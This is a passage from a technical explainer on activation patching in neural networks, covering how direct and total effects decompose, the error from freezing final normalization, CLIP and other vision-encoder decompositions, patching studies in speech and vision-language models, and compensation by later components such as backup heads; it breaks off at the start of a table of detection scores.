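### Total effect equals direct effect plus later changes

The table's breakdown works for any number of blocks. Suppose the experimenter patches the write of block k, and let an asterisk mark values in the patched run. The embedding and the writes before block k are unchanged, so they cancel when one unrolled sum is subtracted from the other:

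hₙ\* − hₙ = (wₖ\* − wₖ) + (wₖ₊₁\* − wₖ₊₁) + … + (wₙ\* − wₙ)

Multiplying by P turns the left side into the total effect of the patch and the first bracket into its direct effect. The remaining brackets are the changes in later writes. This decomposition is exact. An experimenter can obtain the later changes together, by subtracting the direct effect from the total, or one at a time, by recording each block's write in both runs. Later changes that oppose the direct effect can hide an important component, as discussed in the section on compensation.

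Interactions also appear in the changes to later blocks' writes. Suppose that g squares its input instead of copying it. With x = 1, f writes 1, g writes 4, and the output is 6. Denoising f's write raises g's write from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1 + 1 = 2. Noising it lowers g's write from 4 to 1, so the total effect is 1 + 3 = 4. The direct effect is 1 in both experiments, so the interaction, which is the difference of 2 between the total effects, comes entirely from g.

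Early blocks can have large total effects with no direct effect. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave a small Llama model multiple-choice questions under two prompts that differed in one word describing a student, such as "good" or "sharp". They chose questions that the model answered correctly under only one of the prompts, and patched component outputs from the correct run into the incorrect one. To isolate a component's direct effect, they swapped its output only in the final stream, after all the other blocks had run. The first few MLP layers had some of the largest total effects, but only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect, so a ranking by direct effect would have missed the early layers.

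### How strongly later blocks respond

If blocks barely responded to one another, direct effects would be almost the whole story. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the response in seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. For an earlier block i and a later block j, they compute

δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

where h is the stream entering block i. This is the change in block j's write when block i goes from writing nothing to writing its usual vector. For neighbouring layers, the length of δ averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 times the length of the later layer's actual write. At the earliest available checkpoints it was 0.30 to 0.43, so the dependence grew during training.

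These ratios are not shares of the write, since δ can point in a different direction from it. A large δ also doesn't require interaction in the sense of mediation analysis. In the two-block example with x = 1, δ is g(2) − g(1) = 1, half of g's write of 2, although both blocks are linear. Kim and Lim accurately describe δ as computation that the layers produce only together, but this includes a later layer simply passing on what an earlier one wrote.

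They also subtracted δ from the stream just after the later layer and let the rest of the model run. This multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 2.3 and 218, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length raised perplexity less in every model, by a factor of 1.2 to 18.6. So δ matters to the output, but a random vector is a weak control because most random directions have little to do with what later layers use. An equally long piece of the same layer's write would be a stricter control.

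### What freezing the final normalization leaves out

Most transformers normalize the final state before computing the output. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation S, and applies learned weights and constants. Everything except the division is linear, and an experimenter can fold the linear steps into P. Ignoring the learned constants, which cancel in a comparison of two runs, the output is

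Y = Phₙ / S

S depends on the whole final state, so changing one write rescales the contributions of all the others. To keep the unrolled sum, researchers freeze S at its value in the ordinary run. The exact effect of a patch is then

Y\* − Y = P(hₙ\* − hₙ)/S + (S/S\* − 1) × Phₙ\*/S

The first term contains the direct effect and the changes in later writes, both at the frozen scale. The second term is the error from freezing the scale. It can be large even when S hardly changes, because it is proportional to the entire output rather than to the patched component's share.

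Suppose a logit is 10 and patching a head in the last layer has a direct effect of −0.5. If the patch also shortens the stream so that S/S\* is 1.02, the second term is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. The logit then falls by only 0.31, so the frozen calculation, which gives a drop of 0.5, overstates it by more than half.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive an equivalent formula and find that the shift usually goes in this direction. They replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S fell on 91% of these tokens when the replacement came from another text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when the output was set to zero. They suggest that the output of a head with a strong direct effect tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream,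 so removing it shortens the stream.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error for all the attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream and calculated the change in the correct token's logit, once with S frozen and once with S recomputed. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its normalization layers, one by one, with versions that divide by a constant. In the resulting model the difference was zero, as it must be when the divisor is constant.

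The 49% is probably near the upper end of the range for patching experiments, because removing an output tends to change the stream's length more than replacing it with a similar output from another prompt. The error also scales with the quantity being measured, so it would be smaller for a logit difference of 3 than for a raw logit of 15.

Freezing S can be a reasonable choice, because it measures how much this write added to the output the network actually produced. Recomputing S instead predicts what would happen without the write. Poonia and Jain's method recomputes S, since they made the swap before the final normalization and let the normalization run again.

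Each block also normalizes its input as part of its function, so the effects of normalization count among the changes in later writes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether normalization could explain why some heads in GPT-2 Small take over when others are removed. Freezing the scale in every normalization layer improved the score for detecting these backup heads from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so their detection did not depend on rescaling.

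### The CLIP image encoder

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) applies the unrolled sum to CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Training places matching images and captions close together in a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the closest.

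The image encoder that Gandelsman and colleagues studied is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a class token. After the last layer, a matrix P maps the class token's state into the shared space. The unrolled sum therefore has one term for the class token's initial embedding and one for each attention layer's and each MLP's write to that token. They froze the final normalization at its forward-pass values. Freezing it matters less for classification than for logits, because a common rescaling hardly changes which phrase is closest.

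To see which terms matter, they used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. They changed only the final sum, so no later layer could respond. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, after they mean-ablated the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once.

| Encoder | Intact accuracy (%) | All MLP terms averaged (%) | Loss (points) |
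|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

Averaging the attention layers' terms also made little difference until it reached the last four layers, where accuracy fell steeply. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that these four layers account for most of the direct effect.

This does not mean that CLIP could do without its MLPs, because every MLP still ran in the experiment and supplied the later attention layers with input. The sum also excludes what the MLPs write to the patch tokens, since only the class token reaches the output. Mean-ablation removes only what varies between images, so a large contribution that was the same for every image would appear to have no effect.

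A further test supports the importance of the last four layers. In ViT-L-14, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head in those layers with an approximation built from 60 text descriptions, and replaced the remaining terms in the sum with their averages. Accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Judging by the descriptions, some heads seem to specialize in properties such as colour, shape, number or location.

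They used these labels to reduce CLIP's known over-reliance on the background in a set of photographs where water birds may appear against land and land birds against water. In ViT-L-14, replacing the direct contributions of the location heads with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave at most 57.7% across five random choices. The gain was much smaller in ViT-H-14, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

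The sum can be split further, into one term per image patch, because an attention head's write is itself a weighted sum over tokens. These terms form a map of which parts of an image match a phrase. By a late layer, though, a patch's token also contains information that earlier attention layers brought in from elsewhere in the image. The map therefore shows where the information was just before the head moved it, which may not be where it came from.

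### Cumulative ablation as a telescoping sum

Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the attention terms cumulatively, starting with the first layer. Let Aₗ be the accuracy after averaging the terms of layers 1 to l. The loss credited to layer l is Aₗ₋₁ − Aₗ, so the losses add up to the total loss of accuracy.

Unlike the sizes of the terms that sum to the image vector, the accuracy lost by removing each layer depends on the order of removal, because accuracy is not additive. If an early and a late layer are each enough to classify an image correctly, like the two units of an OR circuit, the entire loss is attributed to whichever layer the experimenter removes second. Removing layers from the first upward would therefore make the late layer look essential even if the early one were just as useful.

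Reversing the order is a good check. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) averaged layers from the last one backwards. CLIP's accuracy fell quickly to zero after they had averaged only the last few layers. The late layers are thus essential in both orders, so the order of removal does not explain their importance.

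The same test gave a different result for four encoders trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT). Their accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were averaged. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that these models store useful features redundantly across layers. DINOv2, which was trained on a different image collection, behaved like CLIP. Because the comparison group contains only CLIP and DINOv2, something other than training data may explain the difference.

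### Second-order effects

The direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs are nearly constant, so they reveal little about what individual MLP neurons do. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) therefore traced each neuron's write through the later attention heads and then directly to the output. In the two-block example, this is the path from f through g.

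For one neuron, one later head and one token, the contribution is

(neuron's activation) × (attention weight from the class token) × PWv

where v is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream and W is the matrix the head applies to whatever it moves. The second-order effect is the sum over all tokens and all heads in later layers. It holds the attention weights at their ordinary values, so it needs no patched run.

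In ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, the effects were strongest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. A single direction in the shared space approximated each neuron's effect, so the neuron could be described in words. Many neurons had several unrelated meanings, such as ships and cars.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared this with ordinary ablation, in which they fixed the neurons' activations at their averages and let the rest of the network respond. When they did this to all the neurons in layer 9, accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when they averaged the second-order effects. They attribute the gap to later components compensating for the ablated neurons.

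That is plausible and fits the accounting above. Second-order effects are only one part of the changes in later writes, and the total change can be smaller than this part if the other parts oppose it. But the two ablations also remove different things. A second-order effect is an activation multiplied by an attention weight, so averaging it removes the variation in both, while ordinary ablation lets the attention weights vary from image to image. This difference could explain some of the gap even if nothing compensated.

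The second-order descriptions were nevertheless more useful in practice. Gandelsman and colleagues used them to generate images meant to make CLIP confuse one object with another. For dogs and deer, about 23 of 100 images succeeded, compared with 6 when the descriptions came from ordinary ablation. The method still omits the effects of a neuron's write on where later heads attend and on what later MLPs compute.

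### Extending the sum to other vision encoders

Many vision encoders have extra steps between the blocks and the output, such as pooling or merging neighbouring patches. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the decomposition for these models. Their algorithm works backwards from the final representation through the recorded computation, splitting every linear step into a sum and stopping at nonlinear ones. It could in principle also return second-order terms, but they limited it to direct contributions.

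The unrolled sum also describes the input to any intermediate block, which is the embedding plus all earlier writes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses this to define a circuit in a vision transformer as a set of connections, each carrying one component's write to a later component.

A block's contribution can also be harmful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder in turn and tested how well the model matched images with text. Removing a single head improved average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together improved it further.

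Not every network with skip connections has a final state equal to the sum of the embedding and the blocks' writes. One version of CLIP uses a convolutional image encoder, a ResNet, which applies ReLU after each addition. If the stream is 1 and the first block writes −3, ReLU turns the result, −2, into 0. If the second block then writes 2, the final state is 2, but the embedding and the writes add up to 0. A write that has passed through ReLU is no longer a separate term in the stream. Patching the whole stream would still reproduce the source output, since that requires only that nothing bypass the patch.

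Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decomposed only the end of this network, where a single attention layer combines the last block's activations into the image vector. With the attention weights held at their ordinary values, the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head. Keeping the most important 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 5%. Approximating each pair's contribution with a single direction left accuracy at 70.7%, the same as the intact model, whereas using one direction per neuron gave 66.9%. A neuron's effect apparently differs between heads, and adding up its paths hides these differences. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its path through one particular head responded most to butterfly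 patterns on clothing.

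## What patching experiments found in vision and speech encoders

A model's architecture often determines part of a patching result before the experiment is run, as it does for whole-layer patches in a chain. In experiments on image and speech models, such results appear alongside others that could have come out differently, sometimes in the same graph.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, ViT-B/32, to count black squares and rectangles. Each object exactly filled one or three image patches, and so matched one or three tokens. The model learned to count from 1 to 10 without error, with its classifier predicting the count from the class token.

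In the main experiment, one image contained a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the other contained only A. Huang and Chang patched selected tokens from each run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1".

| Patched tokens | Effect before the first layer | Where the patch changed the answer | Effect after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at B's position | must be complete | early layers | must be zero |
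| The one at A's position | must be zero | middle layers | must be zero |
| Class token | must be zero | final layers | must be complete |

The second and fourth columns follow from the set-up. The images differ only at B's position, so patching those tokens before the first layer is equivalent to adding B to the image or removing it. The other tokens are still identical in both runs at that point. After the last layer, only the class token affects the output.

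The middle of each profile was not fixed in advance, and A's is the most surprising. A is present in both images, yet patching its token from the two-object run made the model count two objects. Attention must have brought information about B into A's token, but that information was imprecise. When the source image had four objects and the target had only one of them, patching the shared object's tokens at layers 6 to 8 raised the count from 1 to 2. Adding one of the missing squares to the patch raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but adding two never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang saw the same general patterns in 20 image pairs.

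They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from a single token's activations. By the middle layers, a probe on the class token was over 90% accurate, although patching that token did not yet change the answer. Probes on object tokens reached 90% only in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer had any effect.

Huang and Chang patched in both directions, and neither patch changed the answer in the middle layers. This class-token result is good evidence that information can be decodable without controlling the output, because using both patches would have let them detect either an AND or an OR relationship between the class token and the other tokens.

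The object token results are less striking. These tokens cannot influence the output after the last layer, although their influence did not have to end several layers earlier. Their strong effect in the middle layers is also compatible with low probe accuracy, because the probe had to identify the exact count from ten options, while the patch only had to shift the answer from 1 to 2.

### Following one direction through the layers

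Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used a similar model, ViT-B/16, to study depth, the distance from the camera to the surface shown in each image patch. At each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to predict depth from a patch's token. For 20 pairs of indoor photographs, Sanghavi then swapped the component along the probe's direction, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged, and measured how far the predictions of later probes moved towards the other image's depth.

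| Layer of the swap | Effect one layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

The effect at the layer of the swap is 100% by construction, because the probe there uses exactly the component that Sanghavi replaced. The setup does not determine the effects at later layers. Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes depth at each layer, because the effect would have stayed near 100% if the residual stream had only carried the signal forward.

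That conclusion doesn't follow, because each layer has its own probe. Let u be the direction swapped at layer L, c the size of the change, and v the weights of the probe at a later layer. If no later block responded to the swap, the skip connections would carry the vector cu forward intact, and the later probe's prediction would change by

c(u · v)

If u = (1, 0) and v = (0.12, 0.99), the change is only 0.12c, even though nothing has overwritten the signal. The low value at layer 1 may therefore mean only that the probes at layers 1 and 2 use different directions. That would not be surprising, since depth probes in the earliest layers had an average error of about 1.1 metres, about the same as probes on a network with random weights. Comparing the probes' weights would show how much of the decay this difference explains.

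Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction altogether, which raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. Both results are close to guaranteed, because a linear probe predicts the same constant for every patch once its direction is gone, and a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the probe's. As Sanghavi acknowledges, such tests don't show that the model uses depth to classify images. Showing that would require measuring the classifier's output.

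### Speech recognition

Image models can also process sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 to classify spectrograms. They then took the output of one MLP at a time from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording and patched it into a run on a rain recording. Patching the first MLP raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753, and patching any one of the first three MLPs changed the model's answer. Information from the rain recording could still reach the output through the skip connections, so these patches might not have changed the answer. The experiment used a single pair of recordings, so it illustrates the method more than it establishes where the model recognises sounds.

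*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studied two larger systems that turn speech into text. Whisper has a 32-layer encoder for the audio and a 32-layer decoder that writes the transcript. Qwen2-Audio combines the same encoder with a language model. The researchers generated 700 spoken sentences containing an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then patched individual components with activations from a run on white noise and checked whether the spoken word appeared in the transcript.

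| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by patching the encoder | 130 of 153 (85.0%) | 171 of 251 (68.1%) |
| Errors corrected by patching the decoder | 126 of 153 (82.4%) | 147 of 251 (58.6%) |
| Errors corrected by either | 136 of 153 (88.9%) | 176 of 251 (70.1%) |

Glazer and colleagues infer that the encoder itself represents which words are likely. They support this with linear probes on its last layer, which distinguished pairs of word categories, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%. This shows that some information about meaning can be decoded from that layer, but not that it causes the errors.

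The patching results don't locate the cause either. In Whisper, 120 of the 136 corrected errors could be fixed by patching either the encoder or the decoder. The decoder receives the audio only through the encoder, so disturbing the encoder also changes what the decoder computes. The totals also seem to count an error as corrected if any of the patches worked, and with so many components to try, some disturbance may well change the output where the model's choice was close. A useful control would count how often the same patches turn a correctly transcribed word into a wrong one.

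Glazer and colleagues also studied Whisper's decoder, which sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. They collected 102 recordings that tend to trigger this and patched in activations from recordings that did not. Cross-attention brings information from the encoder into the decoder. Patching it in decoder layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Patching head 13 in layer 18 alone stopped 78.1%. Patching self-attention or MLPs had no measurable effect. These percentages count stopped loops, and a transcript that no longer loops can still be incorrect.

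### Decoding speech from brain activity

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studied a network that reconstructs speech from recordings made by electrodes in a person's brain. The participant spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently, or only imagined saying them. The network has a convolutional layer with 64 channels, followed by a recurrent network that combines information over time, and then a linear layer that outputs a spectrogram. The network's score is the correlation between this spectrogram and the correct one.

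Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced the entire output of the convolutional or recurrent stage.

| Run | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Spoken aloud, no patch | 0.752 |
| Imagined, no patch | 0.725 |
| Mimed, no patch | 0.569 |
| Spoken-aloud activations patched into an imagined run | 0.954 |
| Spoken-aloud activations patched into a mimed run | 0.954 |
| Imagined activations patched into a spoken-aloud run | 0.177 |

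The paper takes the identical scores of 0.954 as evidence that the spoken-aloud activations are sufficient for accurate decoding, but the architecture guarantees that the scores will match. Each layer receives input only from the one before it, so patching a whole layer reproduces the source output, whichever recording receives the patch. The paper's own formula for the patched output contains only the spoken-aloud activations.

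The scores should also match those of the unpatched source runs, but the patched runs score 0.954 instead of 0.752 and 0.177 instead of 0.725. The two sets of runs must have differed in the network, the recordings or the scoring. For example, the patched runs may have included recordings from the training data.

Partial patches are more informative. If all the patched runs used the same network and scoring, the unpatched scores are 0.954 for spoken-aloud runs and 0.177 for imagined runs. Patching 16 of the 64 channels from spoken-aloud into imagined runs raised the score to between 0.503 and 0.659, closing 42% to 62% of the gap. The reverse patch lowered the score to between 0.932 and 0.940, a drop of only 2% to 3% of the gap. This resembles an OR circuit, in which any of several groups of channels can supply much of the same information.

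Patching a third of the time steps in the recurrent output closed about a third of the gap in either direction. This is close to what one would expect without an experiment, because only a linear layer follows and it handles each time step separately, so the patch splices a third of one spectrogram into another. Patches had the largest effect at early-to-middle time steps, which Maghsoudi and Mishra describe as a causal bottleneck, but the two spectrograms may just differ most in that part of the sentence.

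The study's best-controlled test kept 16 chosen channels from the matching spoken-aloud recording and filled the rest from an unrelated one. The score was 0.666, compared with 0.564 for a random block of 16 channels. In the opposite direction, the chosen and random channels both scored 0.575.

In the later study *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) patched sets of units instead of whole layers. They used a separate decoder for each way of speaking and tested it on held-out recordings from the same participant. Patching a single unit typically changed the correlation by about 0.0001. They then ranked the units by individual effect and patched the best one, the best two, and so on. For mimed and imagined speech, the score rose at first and then fell, and spoken-aloud activations produced the largest gains.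 They conclude that small groups of units carry the useful information and that adding more causes interference.

The curve can rise and then fall without interference. If four units have separate effects of 3, 1, −1 and −2, the running total is 3, 4, 3, 1. The end of the curve is fixed, because patching every unit gives the same score as an ordinary run on the source recording. Interference would be a better explanation if the curve peaked well before the individual effects turned negative. When Maghsoudi and colleagues patched spoken-aloud activations into mimed runs, 94% of the 512 recurrent units had positive effects, so a simple sum would keep rising until about the 480th unit.

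They also compared which units mattered most when the activations came from different ways of speaking. In the recurrent stage, the top units overlapped about five to eight times as much as expected by chance, while in the convolutional stage they overlapped no more than chance. The architecture does not guarantee this difference. Some overlap is expected, though, because both comparisons replace the same target activations, and a unit that adds an error to the target run may rank highly whatever replaces its activation.

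### Patching one token or the whole sequence

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and feeds them, along with a question, to a language model. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed such models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. Some models answered "yellow". Linear probes could identify the pictured colour about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not, so the information was present even when the model answered wrongly.

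Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tested nine models on 100 pictures each, patching activations from a run on the normal yellow banana into the run on the blue one. Replacing every token's state at one layer switched between 60% and 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's state switched at most 1%.

Patching every token at one layer has to produce nearly the whole effect, because it reproduces the source run's answer. (If the answer is longer than one token, later tokens may still have access to unpatched earlier layers.) The flip rate therefore mostly measures how often the model answers "blue" to the first picture and "yellow" to the second, which two unpatched runs would also show. A flip in the opposite direction would require a model that calls the blue banana yellow and the yellow banana blue, yet Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat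 the absence of such flips as evidence of one-way causation.

The researchers chose the layer to patch by decoding the last token's state at each depth and finding where the visible colour first overtook the usual one. Yet replacing the state at that layer hardly ever changed the answer, because later layers could still get the colour from the image tokens. They conclude that last-token patching does not work for vision-language models, but their result applies only to the layer they tested, because replacing the last token's state after the final layer must have the full effect.

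Patching the image tokens and text tokens separately is more informative than replacing all the tokens at once. The table shows how many of 100 answers flipped in six of the models. The second column gives the average depth at which the visible colour overtook the usual one. The researchers used this depth to decide where to patch.

| Model | Depth | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
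|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Image tokens account for most of the effect, but in Qwen2-VL-7B, 25 of the 82 flips required patching image and text tokens together. The text tokens had apparently picked up enough information about the colour to preserve the original answer when only the image tokens were patched. Patching the text tokens alone had no effect, so that test would not reveal their role.

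Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the complete effect of image tokens in the larger models to scale. Another possible explanation, based on the table, is that they patched the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL at an earlier relative depth. Testing both sizes at several matching depths would separate the two explanations.

### Position, subset and depth

When two runs use different images but the same question, and the model answers from the last token, the first and last values of every layer profile are fixed.

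| Patched tokens | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | full effect | full effect |
| All image tokens | full effect | no effect |
| Question tokens, except the last | no effect | no effect |
| Last token | no effect | full effect |

The image-token profile must therefore decline, so experiments can only find where and how it does. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured this in seven models. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly for a clear photograph but wrongly for a blurred, noisy or darkened copy, and patched in the clear photograph's image tokens. This corrected 92% to 100% of the errors at the first layer tested and 0% to 2% at the last. The effect fell below half at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL,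 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. Probes could still extract the answer from the image tokens at layers where patching them no longer corrected the errors.

Bhutani and colleagues tested their code by restoring every token at the first available layer, which had to reproduce the clean answer. They also point out that denoising the text tokens and noising the image tokens create the same mixed state, clean text with a degraded image, so the two experiments aren't independent evidence. Text patches began to correct most errors 1.3 to 4.4 layers before image patches stopped doing so. Between those points, patching either group of tokens usually corrected the error.

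The task also affects patching results. Bhutani and colleagues found that image patches had lost half their effect in LLaVA-1.5 by layer 10, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues still saw almost the full effect at about layer 12. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. When their models named an object, information moved directly from the image tokens to the last token, and patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. When the question was about where one object was relative to another, the information moved into the question tokens first. Giving the model a list of possible answers shifted object naming towards this route through the question tokens. Naming a colour freely and answering a multiple-choice question may therefore produce different layer-by-layer profiles in the same model.

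Finally, a profile depends on which image tokens the experimenter patches. In LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, Bhutani and colleagues needed about 15 of the 576 tokens to get half the effect of patching them all when they chose tokens by attribution patching, but about 127 when they chose at random. Patching the most obvious tokens is not always enough. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on which of two coloured squares is on the left. Patching only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but patching them together with the strips of background around them did. An experimenter who tried only the first patch might have concluded that the image tokens did not carry the order of the squares.

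## When later components compensate

A patch can leave the output almost unchanged even when the patched component matters. The total effect of changing a component's write is its direct effect plus the resulting changes in later writes, so later components can cancel a direct effect of −3 by adding 3 in response.

### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues describe two toy mechanisms that produce this result. A component x copies an input u, a later component f receives both x and u, and the output is y = x + f. The mechanisms differ only in f:

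- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Let u be 3, and suppose the experimenter ablates x by replacing its output with 0.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Run with x ablated | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Direct effect of the ablation | −3 | −3 |
| Change in f | +3 | +3 |
| Total effect of the ablation | 0 | 0 |

The change in f is the same in both columns, so the response to an ablation can't distinguish the mechanisms. The intact run can, because an eraser already writes −3 in that run, whereas a backup writes nothing.

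Self-repair also requires a route from u to f that bypasses x. Patching a whole layer of the fully connected encoder, or the whole residual stream at one depth, removes every such route, while patching a single unit, head or write leaves at least one.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect on that logit when the layer's output was replaced with outputs from other prompts.

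"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than its total effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

Both toy mechanisms seemed to be present. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs, which lower the preferred answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. They named the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

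At middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1 to the logit would have a total effect of only about 0.3. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. This doesn't mean that it restored 92% of the lost logit. Almost all of the response at this layer came from MLPs erasing less, rather than from other heads taking over.

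Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda later looked for self-repair of single heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found partial repair of many heads in the later layers, including some in the last layer, where only the final normalization can compensate.

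### Backup heads in the name task

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

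In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how each head's noising effect changes once the name movers are corrupted:

- L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L10H6 and L11H9 gain 0.10 and 0.07.
- L11H2 goes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24).
- L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly change, although Wang and colleagues had listed them as backups.
- L10H7, a negative name mover, goes from −1.25 to 0.27.

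Removing the name movers could not have changed L9H0's output, because none of them comes before it. Wang and colleagues selected backups by their direct effect after the removal, so a head that had been contributing all along could still be labeled a backup.

L10H7 behaves more like an eraser than a backup, because it lowers the right name's score while the name movers are raising it and stops when they are removed. The drop from 2.57 to 2.29 is therefore probably small because some heads start raising the score and others lower it less.

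### Conditional co-ablation

Methods that test one head at a time cannot distinguish a backup head that is inactive in the intact model from an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, tests every candidate head twice, with and without a chosen set of primary heads.

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Remove the primary heads and treat the resulting output as a new reference.
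3. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the size of the further change.
4. Subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the self-repair example, removing f changes the output by 0 while x is working and by 3 once x is gone. A head scores zero if it is irrelevant or equally important in both conditions. The method measures size as the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the intact run, so it can be used without knowing the right answer. Testing each candidate takes two runs.

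The table shows how well several methods separated the eight documented backups from GPT-2 Small's other heads. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
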